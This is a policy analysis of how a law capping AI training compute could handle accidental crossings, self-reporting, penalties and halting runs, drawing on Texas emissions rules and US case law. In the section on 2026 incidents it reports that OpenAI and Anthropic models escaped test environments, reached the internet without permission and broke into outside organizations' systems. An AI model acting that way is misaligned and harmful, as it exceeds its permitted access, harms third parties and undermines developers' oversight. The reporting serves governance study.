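| Pollutant | Excess emissions, 2004–2015 (tons) | As a share of routine emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide | 123,823 | 1.8% |
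| Volatile organic compounds | 104,202 | 7.5% |
| Propylene (one of these compounds) | 6,527 | 19.7% |
| Carbon monoxide | 89,202 | 2.0% |

For most pollutants, the excess was small compared with what the permits allowed, so excuses had not made the limits meaningless across Texas industry. The excess was much larger in some sectors. Plants that process natural gas liquids released 77,429 tons of excess sulfur dioxide in 8,057 events, equal to 58% of their routine emissions. Zirogiannis and colleagues summarize *Gaming the System*, a 2004 report by the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, which found that several natural gas plants released far more volatile organic compounds as excess emissions in 2003 than they had released routinely the year before. The group's 2016 report, which covered 2014 and 2015, traced most excess sulfur dioxide and volatile organic compounds to oil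 and gas sites, chemical plants, refineries and power plants.

The top 5% of events usually released more pollution than all the others combined. In most industries the median event released less than a ton of a pollutant, while the largest often released more than 1,000 tons. Six refineries accounted for 77% of the excess carbon monoxide from all Texas refineries between 2002 and 2016, but only 35% of the events.

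Estimates of the harm vary with the method. Zirogiannis and colleagues estimated at least $148 million in health damage in 2015, counting only deaths from fine particles. They later used another model and estimated more than $300 million a year.

### How much of the excess was avoidable

If plants used the excuse only for true emergencies, most events should have causes outside the operator's control. Zirogiannis and colleagues used software to sort the explanations in companies' reports. Only a little over 10% of the text was about storms, lightning, floods and the like. Shutdowns, flaring, malfunctions and scheduled repairs were among the most common topics. The events described in the rest of the text were not necessarily avoidable, since a pump can fail in good weather without anyone being careless. But the companies wrote these explanations themselves and had good reason to mention bad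 weather.

The same plants also tend to have excess emissions year after year. Hollingsworth and colleagues ranked Texas facilities by the ratio of excess to routine emissions. Those in the worst 5% from 2006 to 2012 were, on average, at the 81st percentile from 2013 to 2019. If excess emissions were purely bad luck, these plants should have fallen back to around the middle. In any given year, about 56% of the firms reporting to the state had no excess emissions. The pattern suggests that management and equipment matter, though some of it may reflect the type of plant, since a refinery has more equipment that can fail than a simpler facility.

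Some companies also appear to present ordinary operations as accidents. According to a Grist investigation published by The Texas Tribune (2023), companies sometimes report planned work, such as clearing gas from a pipeline before maintenance, as an upset, and they also overstate how long events last. A Houston refinery burned off chemicals for a couple of hours after a power outage in early 2022 but reported an event lasting 15.5 hours. This cut the reported hourly emissions rate nearly eightfold. Averaged over two hours, the emissions would have exceeded the limits for three pollutants.

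### How rarely Texas penalized anyone

In the investigation The Texas Tribune published, Grist counted about 1.1 billion pounds of excess emissions in Texas since 2002. Between 2016 and 2022, the state's regulator classified fewer than 1% of events as "excessive", the finding that triggers corrective action. The regulator reported that 8% of events since its 2019 reforms had led to formal enforcement. It called this appropriately vigorous and told Grist it had increased enforcement over the previous few years.

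The three-year average of excess emissions was nearly 75% higher in 2020 than in 2006. Texas industry also grew rapidly, and better monitoring and reporting probably account for some of the increase, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the limit lost its force.

These figures also don't show that the defense caused the weak enforcement. A regulator that does not want to fine refineries can decline to do so without any written excuse. An Earthjustice lawyer similarly told Grist that clear rules still need an agency willing to enforce them. Isolating the defense's effect would require comparing similar plants with and without it. As of 2022, Hollingsworth and colleagues knew of no study of even the broader question of whether enforcement changes the number of excess events. The repeal of the federal defense from 2023 to 2026 is a poor test because it was short and states had to revise their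 own programs and permits before it could take full effect.

The closest evidence comes from water pollution. Hollingsworth and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Shimshack and Ward, which found that plants keep their ordinary discharges below the permitted level to leave room for accidents. Federal water permits have long included the upset defense, so a narrow excuse does not always remove the incentive to stay below the limit.

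### Industry's reply that perfect compliance is impossible

Companies answer that no machine works all the time. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Reaffirms the Affirmative Defense for Emergency Events* objects to expecting industry to achieve "100% compliance 100% of the time". It argues that without the defense, a company could still contend that an unavoidable emergency was not a violation, but doing so would prolong the litigation and annoy the agency.

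Many pollution controls need a steady, high temperature, so a plant emits more until they have warmed up. If the plant loses power and has to restart, some excess emissions are likely however well it is run. In its 2020 memorandum, the EPA reasoned that removing exemptions would not reduce emissions that operators cannot avoid.

The reply is strong for sudden breakdowns and much weaker for startups. A company usually knows when it will start a plant, and the state can set a separate limit for those hours or prescribe startup procedures. The 2015 order allowed states to do both. An exemption that removes the limit goes further than the technical problem requires.

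"Unavoidable" can also mean "expensive to avoid". Environmental groups told Grist that many companies could install backup generators or equipment that captures vapors before they escape. Hollingsworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to estimate the cost of reducing excess emissions, including backup power, training and accident prevention. Without those estimates, nobody can say how much of the Texas excess was worth preventing.

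### What carries over to a compute limit

Several of the legal holdings depend on the wording of the Clean Air Act. A limit on total training compute would have to be "continuous" only if a legislature wrote that word into the law. Likewise, the phrase "necessary or appropriate", on which the court decided the 2024 case, would apply only if a legislature included it.

The rule against defenses that remove only the penalty also comes from the Act, because Congress gave the choice of penalty to the courts. A legislature writing a compute law could adopt such a defense. The compute version of the upset defense is one, since it removes the penalty but lets the authority restrict the model. If the legislature wants the regulator to write the defense, the statute should say so, because a court might otherwise strike the defense down, as the D.C. Circuit did with the one in the cement rule.

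The distinction between an exemption and a defense is useful under any statute. Suppose a compute law exempted training done while the developer's metering software was down. In case C, where the chips do more work than planned, each day adds about 1.1% of the threshold, so during a ten-day failure the developer could add almost 11% without it counting, and would have little reason to hurry the repair. Under a defense, those ten days would count, and the developer would have to prove that it could not have prevented or shortened the failure.

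If a treaty like MIRI's does not specify which excuses national law may contain, governments could adopt very different ones, and the dispute over whether they had complied would come years later. The EPA's similar dispute with the states has lasted since at least 2008, partly because the agency was trying to remove excuses it had once approved.

The Texas figures on enforcement are less relevant to compute. Texas has had about 3,400 excess events a year, far more than its regulator could investigate closely, while a compute authority would have few crossings to examine. But AI developers would have a stronger incentive to misuse an excuse. A refinery gains nothing from emitting extra sulfur dioxide, and a breakdown usually interrupts its production. Extra training gives a developer a better model, so an excuse that let it keep the model would give it a reason to invent an accident.

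Spreading a training run over more hours, as the refinery did with its emissions, would not evade a compute limit, because the limit applies to the total. But a developer could evade it by relabeling, either describing a planned extension as a metering error, much as pipeline companies describe maintenance as an upset, or classifying training as an experiment that does not count. An estimate filed before the run and logs that the developer cannot alter afterward would make both kinds of relabeling harder.

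Texas also shows the value of recording every excused crossing and its cause. Researchers could identify the plants with repeated excess emissions only because the state required reports and published them.

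## Whether punishing the crossing discourages reporting it

A developer that reports its crossing in case C has to give the authority the compute total, the date and the cause. If the crossing itself is punishable, the developer is admitting an offence and supplying most of the evidence needed to prove it. A developer that thinks nobody else will find out may prefer to keep quiet, even if failing to report is a separate crime. Leaving the crossing unpunished would remove this reason for silence, but developers could then cross the threshold whenever they liked, as long as they reported it.

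### A lower fine for those who report

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyzes this problem for lawbreakers in general. It proposes that people who report themselves pay slightly less than the penalty they could expect, on average, if they stayed silent.

Suppose the fine for a crossing is $100 million and the authority catches 20% of the developers that don't report one. Not reporting then costs $20 million on average. If the authority reduces the fine to $19 million for developers that report, reporting is cheaper. Deterrence hardly changes, because a developer deciding whether to cross now expects to pay $19 million instead of $20 million. The lower fine changes that decision only if the extra training is worth between $19 million and $20 million.

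Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authority doesn't have to spend money detecting developers that come forward, and those developers pay a known fine instead of risking a larger one. The second advantage matters for a small company that could survive a $19 million fine but not a $100 million one. The authority must still be able to catch a fifth of those who stay silent, or reporting would no longer be cheaper on average.

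The same arithmetic applies to a civil charge of twice the cost of the excess compute, or about $20 million for the full run in case C. With a 20% chance of detection, the total penalty for concealing that crossing has to exceed $100 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. Honest reporting is much easier to secure when the developer stops early. If it stopped within an hour and owed only $120,000, a total penalty above $600,000 would be enough.

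A single reduced fine for reporting doesn't suit every developer, because developers differ in how likely they are to be caught. A developer in an inspected data center might face a 60% chance, and one using its own chips abroad only 5%. If the fine for an unreported crossing is $100 million, a $19 million fine for reporting would cut the first developer's expected penalty from $60 million to $19 million, which weakens deterrence. The second developer would still stay silent, because its expected penalty for silence is only $5 million.

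### What early repair is worth

A report also allows someone to fix the problem. Innes (1999) pointed out in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* that polluters who don't report clean up only when an authority catches them. At a 20% detection rate, four out of five concealed spills would never be cleaned up.

A developer can remedy a crossing by stopping the training run, locking away the checkpoints saved after it crossed the threshold, and letting the authority test them. These steps help most before the developer has released the model or used it to build another. An authority could reasonably accept a little less deterrence in return for hearing about a crossing on the day it happens.

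But repair also costs the developer money, and the authority has to account for that when it sets the fine. If the developer in case C has to give up its $10 million of excess training, reporting costs it the fine plus $10 million. Staying silent has an expected cost of 20% of $110 million, or $22 million, assuming that a developer caught later pays the full fine and loses the same training. For reporting to cost less than silence, the fine for reporting must be below $12 million.

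Requiring the developer to give up the whole model could make reporting more expensive than staying silent. If the model is worth $200 million, a developer that stays silent faces a 20% chance of losing $300 million, an expected cost of $60 million, while one that reports loses $200 million even without a fine. Letting the developer keep its last checkpoint below the threshold is therefore important for encouraging honesty as well as for fairness.

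### If monitoring made detection nearly certain

The next table keeps the $100 million fine for a concealed crossing and the $10 million of lost training, and changes only the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Average cost of silence | Reporting pays if its fine is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5.5 million | No fine is low enough |
| 20% | $22 million | $12 million |
| 50% | $55 million | $45 million |
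| 95% | $104.5 million | $94.5 million |

If detection were nearly certain, the authority could charge those who report almost the full fine and still receive reports. But much of the saving that Kaplow and Shavell describe would disappear, because the authority would already be paying to monitor everyone.

Prompt reporting would still matter, because an annual audit might catch every crossing but catch some only after the developer had used the model for months. The authority could raise the fine for each day the developer delayed reporting after learning of the crossing. A notice could also contain information that a compute meter doesn't record, such as why the run exceeded the threshold and who has copies of the model.

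For now, governments depend on developers' own figures, so if a developer conceals a crossing, its own staff are probably the most likely to expose it. A training team can see the token count and knows the model's size.

Angelucci and Han, in an economic analysis of corporate crime, note that schemes offering companies leniency for reporting often also protect the employees involved. Schemes for employees who report on their own are rare and have no consistent rule for the company's penalty. If a compute law protected an engineer who reported first and denied the company a reduced penalty in that case, the company would have a reason to report before any of its engineers did. It would also have a reason to tell fewer people the compute total, so the protection works best alongside a duty to keep logs that the company cannot easily alter or restrict access to.

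### The privilege against self-incrimination

The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves in a criminal case. Courts have still allowed many mandatory reports of crimes, even though such reports would seem to violate it.

The main precedent is *California v. Byers* (1971), a hit-and-run case. Prosecutors charged a driver with passing another car illegally and with failing to stop and give his name after the accident that followed. The Supreme Court voted five to four, without a majority opinion, to uphold the duty to stop and identify oneself. Four justices reasoned that the duty applied to all drivers, that most accidents involve no crime, and that a name is not incriminating in itself. Justice Harlan, the fifth vote, thought the driver did face a real risk of incriminating himself, but upheld the law because the state needed the information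 to regulate driving.

The Court had reached the opposite result in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968). Federal law required professional gamblers to register and pay a tax, although nearly every state prohibited gambling and prosecutors could obtain the registrations. The Court held that the government could not convict a gambler who properly claimed the privilege against self-incrimination as his reason for not registering.

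A compute notice looks like the one in *Byers* if crossing the threshold is lawful or leads only to a civil charge. It looks much more like the registration in *Marchetti* if every crossing is a crime, because only people who have committed the crime would have to send it. The notice would also contain far more than a name. An engineer who had to state when she learned of the crossing and whether training had continued might supply the proof that she crossed knowingly.

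This is another reason to keep the penalty for an accidental crossing civil. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), an oil operator reported a spill, as the Clean Water Act required, and the Coast Guard fined him $500. He objected that the government was using his own report against him. The Supreme Court ruled that the fine was a civil penalty, so the privilege against self-incrimination did not stop the government from using the report.

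Companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. The developer will almost always be a company, so the privilege would rarely excuse a developer from reporting a crossing. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the owner of two small companies refused to hand over their records because doing so might incriminate him. The Court ruled five to four that he had to comply because he held the records on the companies' behalf. Prosecutors could use the contents against him, but they could not tell the jury that he had produced them. Training logs are also company records, so an engineer could not withhold them by claiming the privilege.

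Individual engineers keep the privilege against self-incrimination for their own testimony, but a company can't use their privilege to avoid answering. Under *United States v. Kordel* (1970), it must find someone who can supply the information without incriminating himself. A compute law that makes one engineer responsible for reporting should therefore also let another officer send the company's notice.

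European law gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and documents but could not make a company admit an infringement. Notifying the Commission that a model has crossed 10²⁵ FLOP should not amount to such an admission, because the crossing is lawful and the notice reports a fact.

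### Protecting the person who sends the notice

The spill laws address an individual's fear of self-incrimination by restricting how prosecutors can use the notice. Under section 311(b)(5) of the Clean Water Act, prosecutors can't use it in a criminal case against the natural person who gave it, except in a prosecution for perjury or a false statement. This protection, called use immunity, doesn't cover the company or excuse the spill.

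Until 1990 the protection also covered companies and any evidence that investigators found by following up the notice. Congress removed both protections in the Oil Pollution Act, which it passed after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill. The Superfund law's protection still covers such evidence.

The difference between the Clean Water Act's wording and the Superfund wording could decide the case against an engineer who reports a compute crossing. Suppose her notice leads investigators to chat messages in which she told colleagues to keep training. Under the Clean Water Act's wording, prosecutors could use the messages at trial but not the notice. Under the Superfund wording, they could use the messages only if they had found them some other way.

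In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government can compel testimony despite the privilege against self-incrimination if it uses neither the testimony nor anything derived from it against the witness. The Clean Water Act's protection is narrower, so an engineer might still have a valid reason to refuse to report. A compute law that made accidental crossings criminal would be safer with the Superfund version of the protection.

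Under the broader protection, if the authority learned of the crossing only from the notice, it might have no independent evidence and be unable to prosecute the engineer at all. That seems acceptable when the company still faces a civil charge and the authority can restrict the model. Losing the prosecution would be harder to accept if the defendant were an executive who planned the crossing, so the immunity should cover only the person who gives the notice, as in the spill laws.

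### What drivers do when stopping becomes more dangerous

Two studies of hit-and-run accidents test whether people flee more when being identified would cost them more. Neither changed the penalty for fleeing itself.

*Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay?* (French and Gumus, 2024) studied US states that lowered the legal blood alcohol limit from 0.10% to 0.08%. The change made staying at the scene riskier for drivers whose blood alcohol was between the two limits. States adopted it in different years, so French and Gumus could compare states that had lowered the limit with states that had not. They found the lower limit raised hit-and-run deaths by about 8%.

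Lueders, Hainmueller and Lawrence (2017) examined the opposite kind of change in *Providing driver's licenses to unauthorized immigrants in California improves traffic safety*. In January 2015 California began issuing licenses to immigrants without legal status, and more than 600,000 people received one in the first year. Before then, an unlicensed immigrant who waited for the police after an accident risked losing the car and perhaps being deported. The researchers compared counties where many people obtained the new licenses with counties where few did, before and after the change. The number of accidents did not change noticeably, but hit-and-runs fell by roughly 7% to 10%.

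Both results support the worry that penalizing the underlying conduct discourages people from coming forward. But the effects are modest, and the penalty presumably didn't change what most drivers did. Drivers also decide in seconds, often in a panic, while a company can consult its lawyers. A drunk driver has another reason to flee, because the alcohol will be gone by the next day, whereas training logs last unless someone deletes them.

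### What polluters do when reporting becomes safer

Since 1995 the EPA has offered companies lower penalties for environmental violations that they find and disclose themselves. If a company meets all the conditions of the EPA's Audit Policy, the agency waives the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness, but it can still collect what the company gained from the violation. The company must normally report the violation within 21 days of discovering it and fix the problem within 60.

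*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel 2008) compared facilities that used the policy with others that did not. Disclosure was more likely at facilities that had recently faced enforcement, such as an inspection, and at those in states that gave immunity for disclosed violations. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which reporting depends on both the discount and the fear of being caught. But inspections and immunity laws were not assigned at random. Regulators may inspect facilities that have more violations to disclose, and states that grant immunity may differ in other ways.

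The policy has been less successful at bringing in serious cases. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared disclosed violations with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Companies may be willing to report a missing form but not a large release. A compute authority could likewise receive many notices of runs 1% over the threshold and none of runs 20% over.

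The EPA's Audit Policy gives no discount for violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring. If a compute law copied this condition, a developer that counted its compute every day as required would be ineligible, while one that ignored its logs and later found the crossing by chance might qualify. A compute law should give the discount to any developer that reports promptly after a required count.

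### The European inquiries after the 2026 disclosures

The nearest example from AI is a security incident, not a compute crossing. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible and had escaped from an isolated test environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on July 19 prompted the investigation that, a day later, connected OpenAI's models to the break-in.

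Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that the review found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of outside organizations. By the time of publication, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

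The European Commission's power to fine AI developers began on August 2. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By December 6 the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

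Other developers could conclude that searching their records and publishing what they find will get them investigated. Anthropic's case supports that conclusion better than OpenAI's. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI's role might have come out anyway. But the victims Anthropic had been in touch with had not detected the incidents it disclosed.

It is much less clear that disclosure caused the inquiries. Constantin also reports that the European Commission's first requests covered security and other general topics and went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so a company might have received one without disclosing anything. The Commission also took the subject seriously enough to convene a special meeting of its scientific panel on October 9 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. A regulator would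 be expected to investigate a break-in at another company however it learned of it.

Whether the companies had to report is also unsettled. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents might not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that even this one was. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption covers tests of this kind. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on another recently discovered incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI may have become cautious after the earlier disclosure, but it may equally have thought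 the incident wasn't serious enough to report.

We can't tell from two companies over one summer whether developers will disclose less in future. Nobody knows how many similar incidents other developers found and didn't disclose, before or after the inquiries began. Neither company had received a fine by early December, so there was no penalty to compare with the one for concealment. Both had also made their main disclosures before the Commission could fine anyone, so their behavior is a poor guide to what companies will do now that it can.

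The Commission's eventual decisions will be more informative. Article 101 of the AI Act sets no fixed discount for a company that reports first. If the Commission fines either company, it could state what the fine would have been without the disclosure, and other developers could then make the comparison in Kaplow and Shavell's model with actual fines. They would still have to adjust it for compute, because a training run that passes a threshold usually has no victim who may eventually notice, as a break-in does. The chance of detection is therefore lower, and the discount for reporting has to be larger.

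## What stopping a run achieves and costs

Sending a notice costs a developer almost nothing, but halting a run takes thousands of expensive chips off their scheduled work. A legislature that wants to require developers to stop as well as report has to show that the halt is worth the money.

### How a run stops and resumes

Halting a run is technically simple. Engineers let the chips finish the current step, save a checkpoint and end the program. A checkpoint that allows an exact restart contains the model's parameters, the running averages that the training software uses to adjust them, and the run's position in the data. For the 400-billion-parameter model in case A (the extended run), the parameters take up about 800 gigabytes and the running averages several times as much. The developer can later load the checkpoint onto the same chips or others, and training continues almost as if it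 had never stopped.

A sudden halt loses the training done since the last checkpoint. The developer in case C, whose chips do more work than planned, would lose at most three hours of training if it saved a checkpoint every three hours. Three hours of chip time costs about $270,000 at late-2026 prices. In reinforcement learning, the developer may also lose the model's unfinished attempts.

A developer can lose more if the run stops at an awkward point. Toward the end of pretraining, developers usually shrink the adjustments to the parameters gradually, and the model improves markedly during this phase. A run that halts before the phase is over leaves a weaker model than one would expect from its total compute. Suppose the developer in case A has scheduled the phase for the last few trillion of its 45 trillion tokens. A halt at the threshold, at 41.7 trillion, would cut it short. The developer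 could return to its checkpoint at 38 trillion tokens and complete a shorter version with the 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP still available below the threshold, but only if the counting rule excludes the discarded steps. A developer that expects to reach the threshold can avoid this problem by scheduling the phase to end below it.

### What idle chips cost

Leaving 30,000 chips idle for two weeks wastes about 10.1 million chip-hours. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia H100 rose during 2026 and depends on the type of rental. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year contracts at $2.35 in March, up from $1.70 the previous October. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives separate mid-October figures for completed rentals and advertised rates. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the latest figure,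 for November 28.

| Type of price | Per chip-hour | 30,000 chips for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $23.7 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $27.6 million |
| Implied rental price, November 2026 | $2.95 | $29.7 million |
| Advertised on-demand rate, October 2026 | $3.53 | $35.6 million |

At the November price, halting the run costs about $2.1 million a day, so a two-week halt costs 14% as much as the chips for the whole 100-day run. The $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier is about a third below the November price.

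The developer would waste at most about $30 million on these chips, because it can usually use them for something else, such as serving customers, running experiments or training a smaller model. It might even sublet them, since SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out in early 2026 and that some renters were dividing up their clusters to sublet.

The same shortage makes an interruption riskier for a developer whose booking is about to end. In case C, the run crosses the threshold on day 93 and the booking ends on day 100. A two-week pause would outlast the booking, and the developer might not find another 30,000 chips once it had permission to continue. The rental price also excludes the cost of launching late, which could be much larger for a company racing its competitors.

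### Two weeks of notice without a halt

The EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission and lets it keep training during that time. In case C, the chips add 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so a rule that allowed the same two weeks at a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would let the developer add another 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 15% of the threshold. To use the full two weeks, the developer would have to keep training for a week past the planned end of the run. If the compute used to train leading models grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler reported, it grows by 15% in about five weeks.

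If the developer had 24 hours to report the crossing, it could add only 1.1% more compute before the authority heard of it. It could add about 0.05% if it had to stop the run and was allowed an hour to save the model.

A short notice deadline alone doesn't limit the final total, because the developer can continue the run after sending the notice. But if the authority can order a halt, a 24-hour notice achieves much of what an automatic halt would. The total then rises by 1.1% for the first day and by the same amount for each day the authority takes to decide. The remaining argument for an automatic halt is that authorities can be slow, and that the developer, which profits from the delay, would have an incentive to send an unclear notice that the authority has to ask questions about.

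### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI interrupted some of its largest training runs because its own models had broken into Hugging Face in July and because of the cybersecurity ability of Astra, a model then in development. A compute threshold was not the cause. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the internal safety policy that defines levels of dangerous capability. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before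 paused development over safety.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes most of what stopped. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) covers the restart.

| Work | What happened |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Paused right after the break-in, then resumed one workload at a time |
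| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until August 28 |
| Astra work below the new security standard | Paused from August 7, with much of it still paused on August 18 |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on September 1 |
| Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Continued under stricter controls while the largest run waited |
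| Other research and customer products | Continued |

It isn't clear how far the largest run had got. The August post calls it "planned", while the September post has OpenAI restarting it.

OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming. It required stronger isolation for any workload that runs model-written code, and it cut higher-risk workloads off from the internet. It also required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tool use by its more capable models. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. For the largest run, the company also wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended.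 It moved safety research to the new environments first.

The incident also exposed confusion about who was in charge. OpenAI promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A compute law would settle some of this in advance if it required developers to name one person with the authority to halt a run.

The government had no formal role in the decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). OpenAI also planned to have government agencies test the model. None of its posts on the pause mentions asking an agency for permission to restart.

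### What the pause shows about a compelled halt

The pause shows that a leading developer can interrupt its most important reinforcement learning for two weeks and survive commercially. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no figure. Experts told Forlini that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute, separate from the cost of the paused training.

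OpenAI's pause is much weaker evidence about a government-ordered halt. OpenAI chose when to stop, which work to exempt and what standard to meet before resuming. It also had its own reasons to stop, since its models had broken into its internal systems as well as Hugging Face's. A developer in case C would have no such reason, because its run would be going better than planned and the only problem would be the compute threshold.

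Competition also matters more in a compelled halt, because an order would stop only the developer that crossed the threshold while its rivals continued. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but dropped the commitment in February 2026. Axios quotes its reasoning that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others pressed ahead without strong protections. In August, Anthropic held that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company with these views would probably contest an order, and nobody has yet tested how quickly a court would enforce one.

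A halt at a compute threshold would also end differently. OpenAI could improve its security until the work met its standard, but a developer that has crossed 10²⁶ FLOP can't lower the model's total compute. It can resume only with permission or by going back to an earlier checkpoint, so the length of the halt depends largely on how quickly the authority decides.

### Halting rules for polluters and reactors

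Under section 122.41(c) of the federal permit rules, a plant that exceeds a limit in its US water permit cannot argue in its defense that it would have had to halt operations to comply. The permit does not normally order the plant to shut down, so the company is left to weigh the cost of stopping against the penalty. In case C, the last seven days are worth about $15 million in chip time at November prices, so a penalty well below that would not make the developer stop.

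Section 50.36 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules directly requires reactor operators to halt in some cases. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and needs permission to restart. A more flexible rule covers "limiting conditions for operation", the minimum equipment and performance that safe operation needs. If the plant fails to meet one, the operator must shut down or follow a remedy that the license already prescribes. A typical license gives the operator 72 hours to repair one of its emergency diesel generators and requires a shutdown only if the repair takes longer.

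A compute law could use both rules. A broken compute meter is like a broken generator, because it removes a protection without showing that anything dangerous has happened. The license could give the developer 24 hours to repair the meter or reconstruct the count from another source, and require a pause if the developer can do neither. A confirmed crossing would be like exceeding a safety limit, so the developer would have to stop at once and get permission to resume. Putting these remedies in writing before the run starts avoids arguing about them while each day costs $2 million.

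A compute threshold is only partly comparable to a reactor's safety limit. Engineers derive a reactor's safety limits from the temperatures and pressures its barriers can withstand, while a compute threshold has no such physical basis. But halting a training run is much safer than halting a reactor, because a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down and its shutdown may leave the grid short of power.

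### Stopping automatically

A developer can program a run to stop automatically. In case A, the training software could save a checkpoint and end the run at 41.6 trillion tokens, just below 10²⁶ FLOP. Setting this limit costs almost nothing, but the developer can change it.

Some researchers want to build the compute limit into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would prevent anyone from training beyond an agreed threshold. The controls include tamper-proof FLOP caps, hardware that could automatically shut down a large cluster when it exceeds the threshold, and offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid license that it can check without an internet connection. The researchers compare such controls to income tax that an employer withholds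 from wages, since both prevent a violation instead of punishing it afterward.

If the license in case C covered exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, each of the 30,000 chips would receive an allowance of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP and use it up on day 93. The developer would need a warning shortly before that, or the chips might stop before the developer had saved a checkpoint.

The harder problem is that a chip can count its operations but can't identify their purpose. Evaluations and recomputation therefore use up the allowance, although the European Commission would let developers leave them out of the total. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* reports a gap between hardware counters and software. With that gap, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would stop the run after about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training that counts toward the threshold. In case B, where later training pushes the total over the threshold, the authority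 would have to know about the original 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and license only the remaining 2 × 10²⁵.

A developer could also move its checkpoint to chips without a cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore combine the hardware controls with a global registry of chips, identity checks on buyers, and limits on exports and production. They acknowledge that some of these measures, especially the changes to hardware, are not ready to deploy. For the next few years, a duty to stop will have to rely on the developer's software and on someone checking it.

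### What happens to the weights already made

Halting a run prevents further training, but the developer still has the model. A law has to specify what happens to the weights (the values of the parameters) produced after the run crossed the threshold. The developer could keep them, put them in secure storage, go back to an earlier checkpoint or delete them.

Letting the developer keep and use the weights is consistent with a law like the AI Act, which allows developers to cross the threshold. Under a ban or a license requirement, a halt would have little effect on a developer that had already trained as far as it wanted if the developer could still keep and use the weights.

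Deletion is the harshest option, and it has a precedent in US consumer protection. In 2021 a Federal Trade Commission settlement required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Deletion has serious disadvantages as a first response to a compute crossing. It can't be undone, so if the authority later approved the model in case C, the developer would have to repeat about $15 million of training. It also destroys evidence, because testing the checkpoints may be the only way to find out what the run produced. An inspector can't easily confirm it either, because a copy of the 800 gigabytes of parameters fits on a single portable drive.

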